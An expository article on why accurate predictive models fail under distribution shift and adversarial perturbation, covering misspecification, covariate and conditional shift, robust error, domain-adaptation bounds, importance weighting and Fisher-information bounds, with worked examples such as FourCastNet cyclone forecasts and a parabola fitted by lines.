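# Why accurate predictive models fail under distribution shift and adversarial perturbation

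## What counts as a correct model, a shift and a perturbation

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that guesses an output from an input, such as the name of an object from a photograph or a diagnosis from a patient's record. Developers usually test a model on examples held back from training, which come from the same source as the training data. A model can pass that test almost perfectly and still fail when the inputs in use differ from those it was trained on (distribution shift), or when someone slightly alters an input to cause an error (adversarial perturbation). Researchers have documented both kinds of failure many times, but they disagree about the causes. The disagreement matters in practice because different causes call for different remedies, such as a richer family of models, more data, different data or a different training method.

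In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere, on weather records from 1979 to 2015. One version had the full records. For another, they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which excludes roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. The two versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. On the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018–2023, the version with full records followed the storms' intensification fairly well, though it underpredicted their strength. The other version typically forecast pressures barely below 980 hPa, while the real storms fell below 970. When a forecast began with an already strong storm, this version predicted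 that the storm would weaken, and nothing in its output indicated that the forecasts were unreliable.

The failing version lacked training examples of strong tropical cyclones. Removing them cut the training data by about a quarter, but the smaller quantity does not explain the failure. Sun and colleagues also trained a version with a random quarter of the data removed and the strong storms left in, and it did about as well on Category 5 cyclones as the version trained on everything. The family of networks cannot fully explain the failure either, since the successful versions belong to the same family. The failing version's training data still held plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, but these came from mid-latitude storms, which involve different physics, and they did not help. Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did much less harm, apparently because the network could learn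 from similar storms in another.

Newer systems have reduced the problem. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that an AI model called FGN gave better probabilistic forecasts of storm position than the leading European physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system with a dedicated cyclone database added to its training data. Its intensity forecasts were better than those of specialised regional models. This is consistent with missing training examples being the cause, but the systems differ in too many other ways for this to be a controlled test. The causes of most failures are even harder to separate, and sorting failures by cause requires exact terms.

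### Predictors, risk and likelihood

Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the output. A predictor $f$ assigns to each $x$ either a single guess or a probability for each possible $y$. A loss $\ell$ scores the prediction against what actually happened; in classification the simplest choice is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of a predictor under a distribution $P$ of input–output pairs is its average loss there:

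$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

With the 0–1 loss, risk is just the error rate. The training data come from the source distribution $P_S$, and people use the model on the target distribution $P_T$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, splits the target risk into the source risk and a price for changing distributions:

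$$R_T(f)=R_S(f)+\Delta_{S\to T}(f).$$

This is true by definition, since $\Delta$ is whatever difference remains, but it separates two problems. A larger test sample from the source makes the estimate of $R_S$ more precise but gives no information about $\Delta$.

Training picks one predictor out of a model class, a set of candidates $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ that differ in the setting of their parameters $\theta$. The standard way to pick is maximum likelihood: choose the setting that gives the observed outputs the highest probability, or, what comes to the same thing, the smallest average negative log-likelihood,

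$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

If the class consists of straight lines with bell-shaped noise of fixed width around them, this is ordinary least squares.

### Correct and misspecified models

In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Jacob Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some parameter setting $\theta^*$ matches the true distribution of the output, and misspecified if no setting does. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) explicitly defines the match in terms of the distribution of the output given the input, $p(y\mid x)=p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)$.

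Suppose a clinic records whether each patient has a certain symptom and a certain disease. The disease is present in 80% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. A model class with two free numbers, one probability for each group, is well-specified because it contains the correct setting, (0.8, 0.1). A class with a single probability for everybody is misspecified, and more records can't fix that. The two-number class is still well-specified if a few unrepresentative records lead the clinic to the wrong setting, such as (0.1, 0.8), because the term describes the class and not the setting that training finds.

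Correctness is therefore always relative to a class and a task. The two-number class is correct for predicting the disease from the symptom, but it does not show whether suppressing the symptom would prevent the disease. If the clinic adds a blood test to the inputs, a class that ignores the test will usually become misspecified.

How often real models meet the standard depends on how literally one takes it. Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are so large and expressive that applications are becoming "approximately" well-specified. A reader of Steinhardt's post wondered whether anyone could write down a well-specified model of human behaviour without modelling every neuron in the brain. The first view concerns a good approximation and the second an exact match, so they conflict less than they seem to. It matters, though, whether an approximation that is good on the source stays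 good on the target.

### Covariate shift and conditional shift

A distribution shift is any difference between $P_S$ and $P_T$. Because $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, either factor can change. In a covariate shift, inputs change in frequency while the output given the input keeps its distribution. In a conditional shift, which Zhao calls concept shift, the distribution of the output given the input changes. The clinic can serve again, with the rule "symptom means disease" as the predictor:

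| | Patients with the symptom | Disease given symptom | Disease given no symptom | Error of the rule | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 80% | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Covariate shift | 60% | 80% | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Conditional shift | 20% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 16% |

Under the covariate shift, the rule makes more mistakes because the clinic sees more patients who are hard to diagnose, but no better rule exists. Ge and colleagues therefore measure failure by excess risk, which is the target risk of the fitted model minus the lowest target risk that any model in the class achieves. This measure is lenient when the class is misspecified, because even the best model in the class is flawed. Under the conditional shift, the old rule is no longer the best one. Most patients with the symptom now don't have the disease, and a clinic that kept the old rule would lose four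 percentage points of accuracy.

The kind of shift can depend on what the clinic records. Suppose the change happened because half of the patients with the symptom now have a mild virus instead of the disease. If the records include a virus test, the same change is a covariate shift, because the probability of the disease given the inputs is unchanged. Patients with the symptom and no virus still have the disease 80% of the time, and patients with the virus have only become more common. Many conditional shifts are probably caused by a change in some unrecorded quantity.

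The distinction matters for repair because when only the output given the input changes, the inputs look the same as before, and nobody can detect or correct the shift without fresh labels. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports experiments on this with CLINC, a set of user requests, and a system that may decline to answer. When requests outside the system's scope became more common, an out-of-date policy was right on 75.3% of the requests it answered. Reweighting the data by the new frequencies restored the figure to 93.5%, though the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. This change in output frequencies is label shift, which normally alters $P(y\mid x)$ too and so counts here as a conditional shift, but it is tractable because it also changes the inputs. When the input distribution was held fixed, reweighting had no change in the inputs to use. Fresh labels helped at a mild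 level of shift but cut coverage roughly in half, and at twice that level the recalibrated system declined to answer anything.

Covariate shift is especially hard to handle when the target contains inputs that the source never produces. Zhao gives a short proof that source data alone cannot determine how to label these inputs. Suppose a region $A$ has probability zero under the source and positive probability under the target. Two labelling rules can agree everywhere outside $A$ and give opposite labels inside it. Both rules generate identical training data, so any learner returns the same predictor for both, and that predictor must be wrong on $A$ for at least one of them. FourCastNet faced a similar problem when it was trained without strong cyclones and then tested on them, because the physics was the same but the inputs were new. The proof assumes that the labels in $A$ could be anything,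 so it does not apply when the labelling rule belongs to a known model class narrow enough that labels outside $A$ constrain those inside it.

### Perturbations and robust error

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the error of a classifier under attack by a small change to the usual formula. Side by side:

$$\text{ordinary error}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x)\neq y\big],$$

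$$\text{robust error}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\exists\,x'\in B(x):\ f(x')\neq y\big].$$

Here $B(x)$ is the set of inputs the adversary may substitute for $x$. In a common choice of $B(x)$, each coordinate can change by at most $\varepsilon$, which for an image means a slight change to the brightness of each pixel. Since $x$ itself belongs to $B(x)$, robust error is never lower than ordinary error.

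Robust error can be far higher than ordinary error. Suppose the input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the true label is always +1, and a classifier predicts +1 except on a hundred evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00001 wide. Its ordinary error is 0.1%. An adversary who can move the input by up to 0.005 can reach one of these intervals from anywhere, so the robust error is 100%. Schmidt and colleagues point out more generally that a model can perform well on ordinary inputs despite adversarial ones, as long as the adversarial inputs make up very little of the distribution.

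In this formula, the adversary chooses the worst allowed input for the particular model $f$, whereas a distribution shift, such as a new hospital or a new climate, is the same for every model. The formula also holds $y$ fixed, so the classifier must give the changed input the label of the original. That is reasonable only if $B(x)$ is small enough that no allowed change alters the correct label.

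Some work described as "adversarial" drops this condition. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) took proteins with a known binding site for a small molecule and replaced the amino acids that hold the molecule in place. In one protein they replaced all of these with glycine, the smallest amino acid, and AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still placed the molecule in the same position. Over a set of 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept its prediction in more than half of the cases it had originally got right. Robust error would count these unchanged predictions as correct, even though the right answer had changed. In the terms used here, the experiment is a covariate shift because the proteins are unusual but the chemistry is the same.

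### Hidden variables

A latent variable is a quantity in the model that nobody observes and that an analyst must infer. Blei, in *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*, describes a latent variable model as a probabilistic model of hidden and observed variables together, in which the hidden ones encode patterns in the data. In an example of Steinhardt's, $y$ is the drink a customer buys, $x$ is what the seller knows about the customer, and the latent $z$ is how much the customer values each drink. The model describes $y$ and $z$ jointly, but the data bear only on the total

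$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_z p_\theta(y,z\mid x).$$

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. Zhao gives an example of a quantity that is not identifiable. In a common model of human preferences, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' hidden rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change any of these probabilities, so even infinitely many comparisons could not determine the constant.

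### The dispute over the cause

Steinhardt wrote his post for people who want more from a model than predictions of the kind it was trained on, such as scientists testing a theory, economists choosing a policy, and engineers trying to infer a driver's values from their steering. He says that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters as the data grow if the model class is well-specified and some technical conditions hold. A misspecified class has no true parameters to recover. Even if we define the best-scoring parameters as correct, they may predict badly in circumstances unlike the training data, as a straight line fitted to one stretch of a parabola does elsewhere on the curve.

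He distinguishes misspecification error from overfitting. Overfitting happens when there is too little data for the model's complexity and noise drives the estimate, so more data fixes it. Misspecification error can persist however much data there is, because "the best-performing model is different in different scenarios".

Steinhardt argues that latent variables make the problem worse. Because a customer's tastes may be real even when the model of them is wrong, people can easily mistake the fitted $z$ for those tastes. Suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days and the seller has no record of the temperature. The fitted model may attribute the effect to another variable that tracks temperature, become less certain about everyone's tastes, or assign the drinks more similar values. Its sales predictions can remain good in all these cases. Steinhardt proposes judging a fitted model by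 its predictions across many distributions that could have arisen, but concedes that it is unclear how to train for this when the data come from only one.

In a reply under the post, Adhyyan Narang blamed the data. Narang argued that fragile prediction can also occur in a well-specified model that has too few data, and that wrong inferences about latent variables come from limits of the data too. There may be too few data, which can hurt even a well-specified model, or the data may be plentiful but "not rich enough to identify latents", which Narang says would happen only in a misspecified model. A million more sales records without temperatures would address a shortage of data but would not make the data any richer in this sense.

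For the claim about prediction, the reply cites *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021), which analyses an overparameterised model built from Fourier waves. Other researchers had traced adversarial failure to inputs with very many dimensions, misspecification, mislabelled examples, or higher sample complexity, meaning that robustness takes more training examples than ordinary accuracy does. The model was designed to exclude all four. Its classifier is an interpolator, a function that matches every training example exactly. Narang and colleagues attribute its fragility to the training procedure's inductive bias, which is its preference for one interpolator among the many that fit equally well. The reply instead attributes the fragility to a shortage of data. The two explanations are compatible, because in the analysis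 the number of waves stays far larger than the number of examples even as the number of examples grows without limit. However, they suggest different remedies.

Another reader asked Narang whether an adversarial perturbation is itself a misspecification. The answer depends on whether the model class must contain the true rule only for naturally occurring inputs or also for inputs an adversary has altered. The Fourier example counts as well-specified because its class contains the true rule for naturally occurring inputs.

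## Misspecified models under distribution shift

Steinhardt's example of fitting a straight line to part of a parabola is simple enough to work out in full, but it helps to know first what maximum likelihood finds when no parameter setting makes the model correct.

### The best-fitting parameter

As the data grow, the average negative log-likelihood of each parameter setting approaches its expected value under the source, and training approaches the setting with the lowest expected value. Lecture notes from Stanford rearrange this expectation to show which setting that is. With inputs included, the rearrangement is

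$$\mathbb{E}_{P_S}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P_S}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_S}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\theta$. The second averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of the output is from the true one, which is zero only when the two match. Maximum likelihood therefore approaches the best-fitting parameter for the source,

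$$\theta^*_S=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_S}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Halbert White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is misspecified. That limit may differ from the quantity the analyst wanted, and the standard significance tests become invalid, so White supplied more general ones. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's monograph on misspecification, notes that the estimates often still follow the usual bell curve around the limit. A misspecified model can therefore give a stable estimate with narrow error bars, so stability is not evidence that the model is correct.

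The average in the formula runs over source inputs, so common inputs count for more than rare ones. This makes no difference if the model is correct, because the true parameter makes the divergence zero at every input and is therefore optimal under every input distribution. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, credits a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira with the first analysis of this fact. In a misspecified class, improving the fit at some inputs usually worsens it at others, so the best-fitting parameter depends on how often each input occurs, and a covariate shift can change it.

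### The parabola in numbers

Suppose that $y=x^2$ and the model class consists of straight lines with bell-shaped noise of fixed width, so that the best-fitting line is the least-squares line. If $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the slope is the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the averages, 1/2 and 1/3, which makes it $x-1/6$. The same calculation for other inputs gives the rest of this table:

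| Inputs used for fitting | Best line | Mean squared error on [0,1] | Mean squared error on [2,3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] | $x-0.17$ | 0.006 (1/180) | 17.3 |
| Uniform on [2,3] | $5x-6.17$ | 17.3 | 0.006 (1/180) |
| Half from each range | $3x-1.17$ | 0.34 | 0.34 |

On $[0,1]$ the first line accounts for 94% of the variance in $y$, and a test on fresh data from that range would confirm it. The line fails on $[2,3]$ because no single line fits both ranges well, although a different line fits $[2,3]$ as well as the first fits $[0,1]$.

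### Joint error

Theories of domain adaptation, the use of labelled source data to predict on a target without labels, contain a term for exactly this conflict. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the classical bound for a two-way classifier $h$ and a model class $\mathcal F$:

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}_S(h)+\lambda+\mathrm{disc},\qquad \lambda=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[\mathrm{err}_S(f)+\mathrm{err}_T(f)\big].$$

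Here $\lambda$ is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that one member of the class can achieve. The discrepancy, $\mathrm{disc}$, is the largest increase, from source inputs to target inputs, in how often $h$ disagrees with any one member of the class. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it.

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the classifier that achieves the joint error. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $f^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most $\mathrm{disc}$ more often than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

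The theorem concerns classification, but the same sum with squared error shows what $\lambda$ measures. For the parabola's two ranges, the sum is about 0.68, because the best single line for both has an error of 0.34 on each. The errors of the best separate lines add up to only 0.01. Source data and unlabelled target inputs don't reveal this gap, so estimating $\lambda$ generally requires target labels.

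Stavropoulos leaves $\lambda$ in place and removes another term. Even a perfectly trained $h$ has some source error if the class is misspecified or the labels are noisy, and the classical bound adds that error to $\lambda$, which already includes a source error. The replacement is the shift multiaccuracy error,

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\Pr_T[h(x)\neq f(x)]-\Pr_S[y\neq f(x)]\Big).$$

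$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)$ is small when, for every $f$, $h$ disagrees with $f$ on the target at most slightly more often than $f$ errs on the source. Labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate it. Since $h$ errs on the target only where $f^*$ errs or the two disagree, the target error is at most $\lambda+\mathrm{SMAE}(h)$. A known training method can reduce $\mathrm{SMAE}(h)$ to roughly the discrepancy, which removes the separate source-error term from the bound. If there is no shift and the best classifier errs 5% of the time, $\lambda$ is 10%, the classical guarantee is 15%, and the new one is about 10%. The new bound is tighter, but it does not help with the parabola's problem because it still includes $\lambda$, which is unavoidable in the worst case.

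Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, replace the joint error. Some earlier bounds had replaced it with a term for conditional shift, the average gap between the source's labelling rule and the target's, but that gap is not well defined at inputs that occur in only one of the two distributions. Chen and Xia instead pair source inputs with target inputs so that the inputs in each pair are close on average, and compare the output distributions within each pair. Their bound is the source error plus a term for the distance between paired inputs and a term for the difference between paired outputs, each multiplied by a constant for how sharply the model or the loss can change.

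Both terms can be estimated from labelled samples, so the method needs target labels. Chen and Xia tried it on a competition task, predicting the temperature stability of mutated enzymes, by training a network on 60 enzyme families and testing it on each of 120 others. The estimated bound was generally just above the actual error, and they attributed the network's failure to a large conditional shift between families.

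That attribution needs care when the inputs lie far apart. With the parabola, every way of pairing points in $[0,1]$ with points in $[2,3]$ gives an average output difference of 6, even though the rule $y=x^2$ never changes. A pure covariate shift between separate ranges is therefore partly counted as a conditional shift. The same effect may account for part of the enzyme result.

### Importance weighting

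Shimodaira's 2000 paper also proposed a remedy, now called importance weighting. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, explain its derivation. Under a covariate shift, the source and target differ only in how often each input occurs, so the target risk is equal to a weighted source risk:

$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

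In practice, an analyst estimates the density ratio $w$ from unlabelled source and target inputs, then weights the loss of each labelled source example by $w$ at its input and minimises the weighted average. An input three times as common in the target as in the source counts three times. As the data grow, the fitted parameter approaches the one that fits the target best.

Suppose that 99% of source inputs fall on $[0,1]$ and 1% on $[2,3]$, and that the target has these shares reversed. Ordinary least squares approaches the line $1.67x-0.48$, whose mean squared error is 0.12 on the source and 7.8 on the target. With weights of 99 for inputs on $[2,3]$ and 1/99 for inputs on $[0,1]$, the fit approaches $4.33x-4.46$, whose error on the target is 0.12, the lowest any line can reach. The linear class is still misspecified, and the new line would do badly on the source, because weighting only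 makes the line fit better where target inputs are common.

This example also shows a drawback of weighting. In a sample of 1,000 source examples, about ten fall on $[2,3]$, and they carry 99% of the total weight. If the outputs are noisy, the noise in those ten largely determines the line. Shimodaira therefore allowed a partial correction, in which the analyst raises the weights to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on the severity of the shift, the noise, the accuracy of the estimated ratio and the degree of misspecification, none of which the analyst knows. Another option is to cap the largest weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a cap that rises at a suitable rate as the data grow can make the weighted fit converge faster than it does with full weights.

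Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, avoid estimating the ratio at all. They fit the sum of two functions, $f+b$, to the labelled source data and penalise $b$ for being large on target inputs. Then they discard $b$ and predict with $f$. The second function can absorb patterns that matter only on the source, which leaves $f$ free to fit the inputs the two distributions share. With unlimited data and a flexible enough $b$, this amounts to minimising the target error with each input weighted by

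$$\frac{P_S(x)}{P_S(x)+c\,P_T(x)},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the penalty. This weight always lies between 0 and 1. In tests on regression problems and on a shifted set of small photographs, the method did better on the target than training without correction.

Yamamoto and Wainwright emphasise that their weights stay bounded even when source and target have no inputs in common, but bounded weights can be uninformative. If the source covers only $[0,1]$ and the target only $[2,3]$, the new weight is zero on the entire target, and every line gets the same score. No reweighting of the source can supply the missing outputs on $[2,3]$. Ordinary importance weighting also fails here, more visibly, because its ratio has a zero in the denominator.

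All of these methods also need a sample of target inputs. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case where none is available. It assumes that only some inputs affect the output and that the analyst fits a linear model that omits a nonlinear effect. If an irrelevant input is correlated with the omitted effect in the source, least squares gives that input a nonzero coefficient as a proxy for the effect. This improves predictions until the correlation changes. Kuang and colleagues weight the training examples so that the inputs become uncorrelated with one another, which makes the irrelevant input much less useful as a proxy. They accept that, on data that resemble the source, the result may predict worse than an ordinary fit.

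### Whether flexibility removes the problem

One reader of Steinhardt's post objected that a capable learner would not keep fitting a line to data that obviously follow a parabola, but would try other kinds of curve until it found a class that appeared well-specified. This is right for the parabola, because the quadratic class contains the true function, and with enough data from $[0,1]$ a quadratic fit also predicts well on $[2,3]$. The objection is less convincing when nobody knows which kind of curve to try, and the usual response then is to choose a very flexible class.

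Gogolashvili and colleagues studied this case with kernel ridge regression, which fits a function by least squares plus a penalty on complicated functions. The kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs, determines the class of functions available, from straight lines to almost any shape. They prove that the fit converges to the best approximation within the class, and that this approximation depends on the weights when the class is misspecified. If the class contains the truth, the fit converges to the truth with any reasonable weights, including equal ones, so weighting removes no bias and can add noise. Ge and colleagues prove a related result for parametric models, where unweighted maximum likelihood is more efficient than weighted if the model is correct.

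In a simulation, Gogolashvili and colleagues used a kernel that favours smooth functions and moved the average input from 0 in the source to 1.5 in the target. The unweighted fit was slightly better when the true function was smooth, but weighting helped when it was nearly a step function. This kernel can approximate a step arbitrarily closely given unlimited data, but with a finite sample the penalty keeps the fit smooth. A class that is nearly correct in theory can therefore behave like a misspecified one when data are limited. Some large classes are misspecified even in theory, such as those that add a separate effect for each input and leave out interactions.

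The evidence on overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than training examples, is mixed. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which weighting affected a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network separated the classes, probably because a network that fits every example has almost no loss left to reweight. Other work found that extra parameters made models more robust to covariate shift, which Gogolashvili and colleagues attribute to the larger model class coming closer to the true function. However, a network may still be wrong where source data are sparse, even if weighting no longer affects it.

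Regression may also fail under shift when the model class contains a function close to the truth at every input. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies this case. Joint error is small here, unlike in the parabola example, because that function predicts well on both source and target. Ordinary least squares can still pick a different function that is slightly better on the source but much worse on inputs that are rare in the source. The density ratio can then multiply the error due to misspecification. The paper gives an algorithm that avoids this amplification, so the damage comes partly from the fitting method.

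More flexible models also need more data. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, note that a larger kernel class is more likely to contain the true function but may be slower to learn. When the weights are bounded and the true function is as rough as the class allows, halving the error bound in Gogolashvili and colleagues' paper takes about 4 times as much data for a class with finitely many parameters and 16 times as much for the largest classes they consider. If the weights can be arbitrarily large and the analyst does not cap them, the factor is 16 for every class.

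These figures assume that the source covers the target, and they can be far larger when the model has to extrapolate. Suppose 10,000 examples of $y=x^2$ fall on $[0,1]$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the task is to predict the output at $x=2.5$, where the true value is 6.25. The classes of polynomials of degree at most 2, 3, 4 and 5 are all correct, because each contains $x^2$. The typical error of the least-squares prediction at $x=2.5$ is about 0.05 for degree 2, 0.4 for degree 3, 3 for degree 4 and 25 for degree 5. On the source, going from degree 2 to degree 5 only doubles a tiny average squared error, so the difference would be hard to detect in an ordinary test. To match the quadratic's accuracy at $x=2.5$, the degree-5 fit would need about 225,000 times as many examples. A class that allowed any continuation beyond $x=1$ would also contain the true function, but by Zhao's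 argument about unseen regions, no amount of data from $[0,1]$ would be enough.

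## Correct models with too little data under distribution shift

The polynomial classes were all correct, but noise in the examples moved the fitted coefficients slightly away from their true values, and the long extrapolation magnified these errors. Sampling error can also spoil predictions without extrapolation if many of the target's inputs are rare in the source. Narang was therefore right that a correct model with too little data can predict badly, at least under covariate shift. Ge and colleagues prove how badly such a model can predict, and their result is easiest to follow from a small example.

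### A shop that rarely changes its price

Suppose a shop predicts its daily sales from the footfall outside and its price, both measured as departures from their usual levels. Sales are a linear function of the two, plus bell-shaped noise of variance 1, so a linear model is correct. The shop has records for 1,000 days. Footfall had a variance of 1. The price was at its usual level on 990 days and one unit above or below it on the other 10, so its variance was 0.01. The shop now plans to set its price one unit above or below the usual level every day, which raises this variance to 1 and changes nothing else.

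The two inputs are uncorrelated, so the variance of each least-squares coefficient is the noise variance divided by the number of examples times the variance of the input. An error in a coefficient does more harm the more its input varies. The coefficient's contribution to the excess squared error is its own variance times the variance of its input:

| Coefficient | Variance of the estimate | Excess error on old days | Excess error on new days |
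|---|---|---|---|
| Footfall | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Price | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 0.002 | 0.101 |

On days like those in the records, the fitted model has a mean squared error of about 1.002, against 1 for the true function, so an ordinary test would reveal no problem. On the new days, the excess error is fifty times larger, about 0.1. The price coefficient is typically off by about 0.3. If a one-unit price rise lowers sales by 0.3, about one fit in six will have the wrong sign and predict higher sales at the higher price. The excess error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so reducing it to 0.002 on the new days would take about 50,000 days of records like the old ones.

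If the price had changed on only one day in 1,000, the shop would need about 500,000 days of data, and at one day in 10,000, about 5 million. If the price had never changed, no amount of data would be enough, because every value of the price coefficient would fit the records equally well. The coefficient would then not be identifiable. The same happens if two inputs always change together. As price changes become rarer, the shop therefore needs more and more data, until no amount can identify the coefficient, even though the model is correct throughout. Narang expected such uninformative data to matter only in misspecified models, although that remark was about latent variables.

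### Fisher information and the trace formula

Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter. Picture the negative log-likelihood as a curve over the possible values of the parameter. If the curve bends sharply upwards around the true value, slightly wrong values fit noticeably worse, and a modest amount of data pins the parameter down. If the curve is nearly flat, many values fit almost equally well. The Fisher information is the expected curvature per example at the true value. With several parameters it is a matrix, which gives the curvature in every direction:

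$$\mathcal I_S=\mathbb E_{x\sim P_S,\;y\sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\nabla^2_\theta\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The target version, $\mathcal I_T$, averages over target inputs instead. In the shop, both matrices are diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.01 for $\mathcal I_S$ and 1 and 1 for $\mathcal I_T$.

With enough data, the errors of the maximum likelihood estimate have a covariance close to $\mathcal I_S^{-1}/n$, so little information about a parameter means a large error in it. $\mathcal I_T$ measures how much these errors cost on the target. Because the model is correct, $\theta^*$ is the best setting there too, and a small error $e$ raises the target risk by about $\tfrac12 e^\top\mathcal I_T\,e$. Averaging over the errors gives

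$$\mathbb E[\text{excess target risk}]\approx\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})}{2n},$$

where the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the shop it is $1/1+1/0.01=101$. Dividing by 1,000 gives the 0.101 in the table. The factor of ½ drops out because the log-likelihood loss here is half the squared error.

If the source and target distributions are the same, the trace equals the number of parameters, $d$. The excess error in an ordinary test therefore depends on the number of parameters and examples, not on how rarely the price moved.

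Ge and colleagues turn this approximation into a theorem about finite samples. Once $n$ exceeds a certain threshold, the excess target risk of maximum likelihood is, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, no more than

$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})\,\log(d/\delta)}{n}$$

for some constant $c$. They also prove that no other method does much better. Given enough data, any method has an expected excess risk of at least about $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})/(50n)$ for some parameter setting in any small region. (The statement has to be about the worst setting, because a method that always returned the same answer would be perfect whenever that answer happened to be true.) Apart from the logarithm, the two bounds differ only by a constant factor. The lower bound applies even to methods that know both input distributions exactly, so a large sample of unlabelled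 target inputs would not help much. Shimodaira had shown in 2000 that plain maximum likelihood is the best of the weighted likelihood methods as the data grow without limit. The new result covers finite samples and every method.

The theorem assumes a correct model and a pure covariate shift. It also requires the following:

- Sample averages of the loss's slope and curvature settle near their expected values at the usual rate, and the loss has a bounded third derivative.
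- The training loss has a single minimum.
- For the lower bound, the Fisher information changes smoothly near the true parameter, and the target risk is convex in the parameters.
- Both information matrices are positive definite, which means that the data carry some information about every combination of parameters. A shop that never changes its price violates this condition.

A single minimum is not always required. Ge and colleagues consider a model whose output is a squared linear function plus noise, so $\theta$ and $-\theta$ fit equally well. A similar bound still holds because both parameter values give the same predictions.

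A shift can raise the error of a correct model even if the shift has no effect on the output. In a logistic regression example, a standard model for yes-or-no outputs, Ge and colleagues move the target inputs a distance $r$ in a direction that doesn't affect the output. Because of noise, the fitted model still gives that direction a small nonzero coefficient, and the shift magnifies the coefficient's effect on the predictions. The excess risk is of order $(d+r^2)/n$, compared with $d/n$ without the shift.

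### Weighting a correct model

When the model is correct, importance weighting has no bias to remove, but it can add noise. In the shop example, the 10 days with a changed price get a weight of 100 and the other 990 get zero, because the usual price never occurs in the target distribution. The weighted fit therefore discards 990 days that were informative about footfall. Its excess error on the new days is about 0.2, twice that of the unweighted fit.

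Ge and colleagues show that this is general. For a weighted fit, the quantity that takes the place of the trace is

$$\mathrm{Tr}(G_wH_w^{-1}),\qquad G_w=\mathbb E_S\big[w^2\,\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top\big],\quad H_w=\mathbb E_T\big[\nabla^2\ell\big],$$

and in a correct model it is never smaller than $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})$. The weights enter squared, so a few large ones can be very costly. Suppose a linear regression has ten independent inputs with standard normal distributions, and the target moves their joint mean by a distance of 3. The trace rises from 10 to 19, so the plain fit needs about twice as much data as it would without the shift. The average squared weight is about 8,100, and full weighting would need over 5,000 times as much data as the plain fit to reach the same error.

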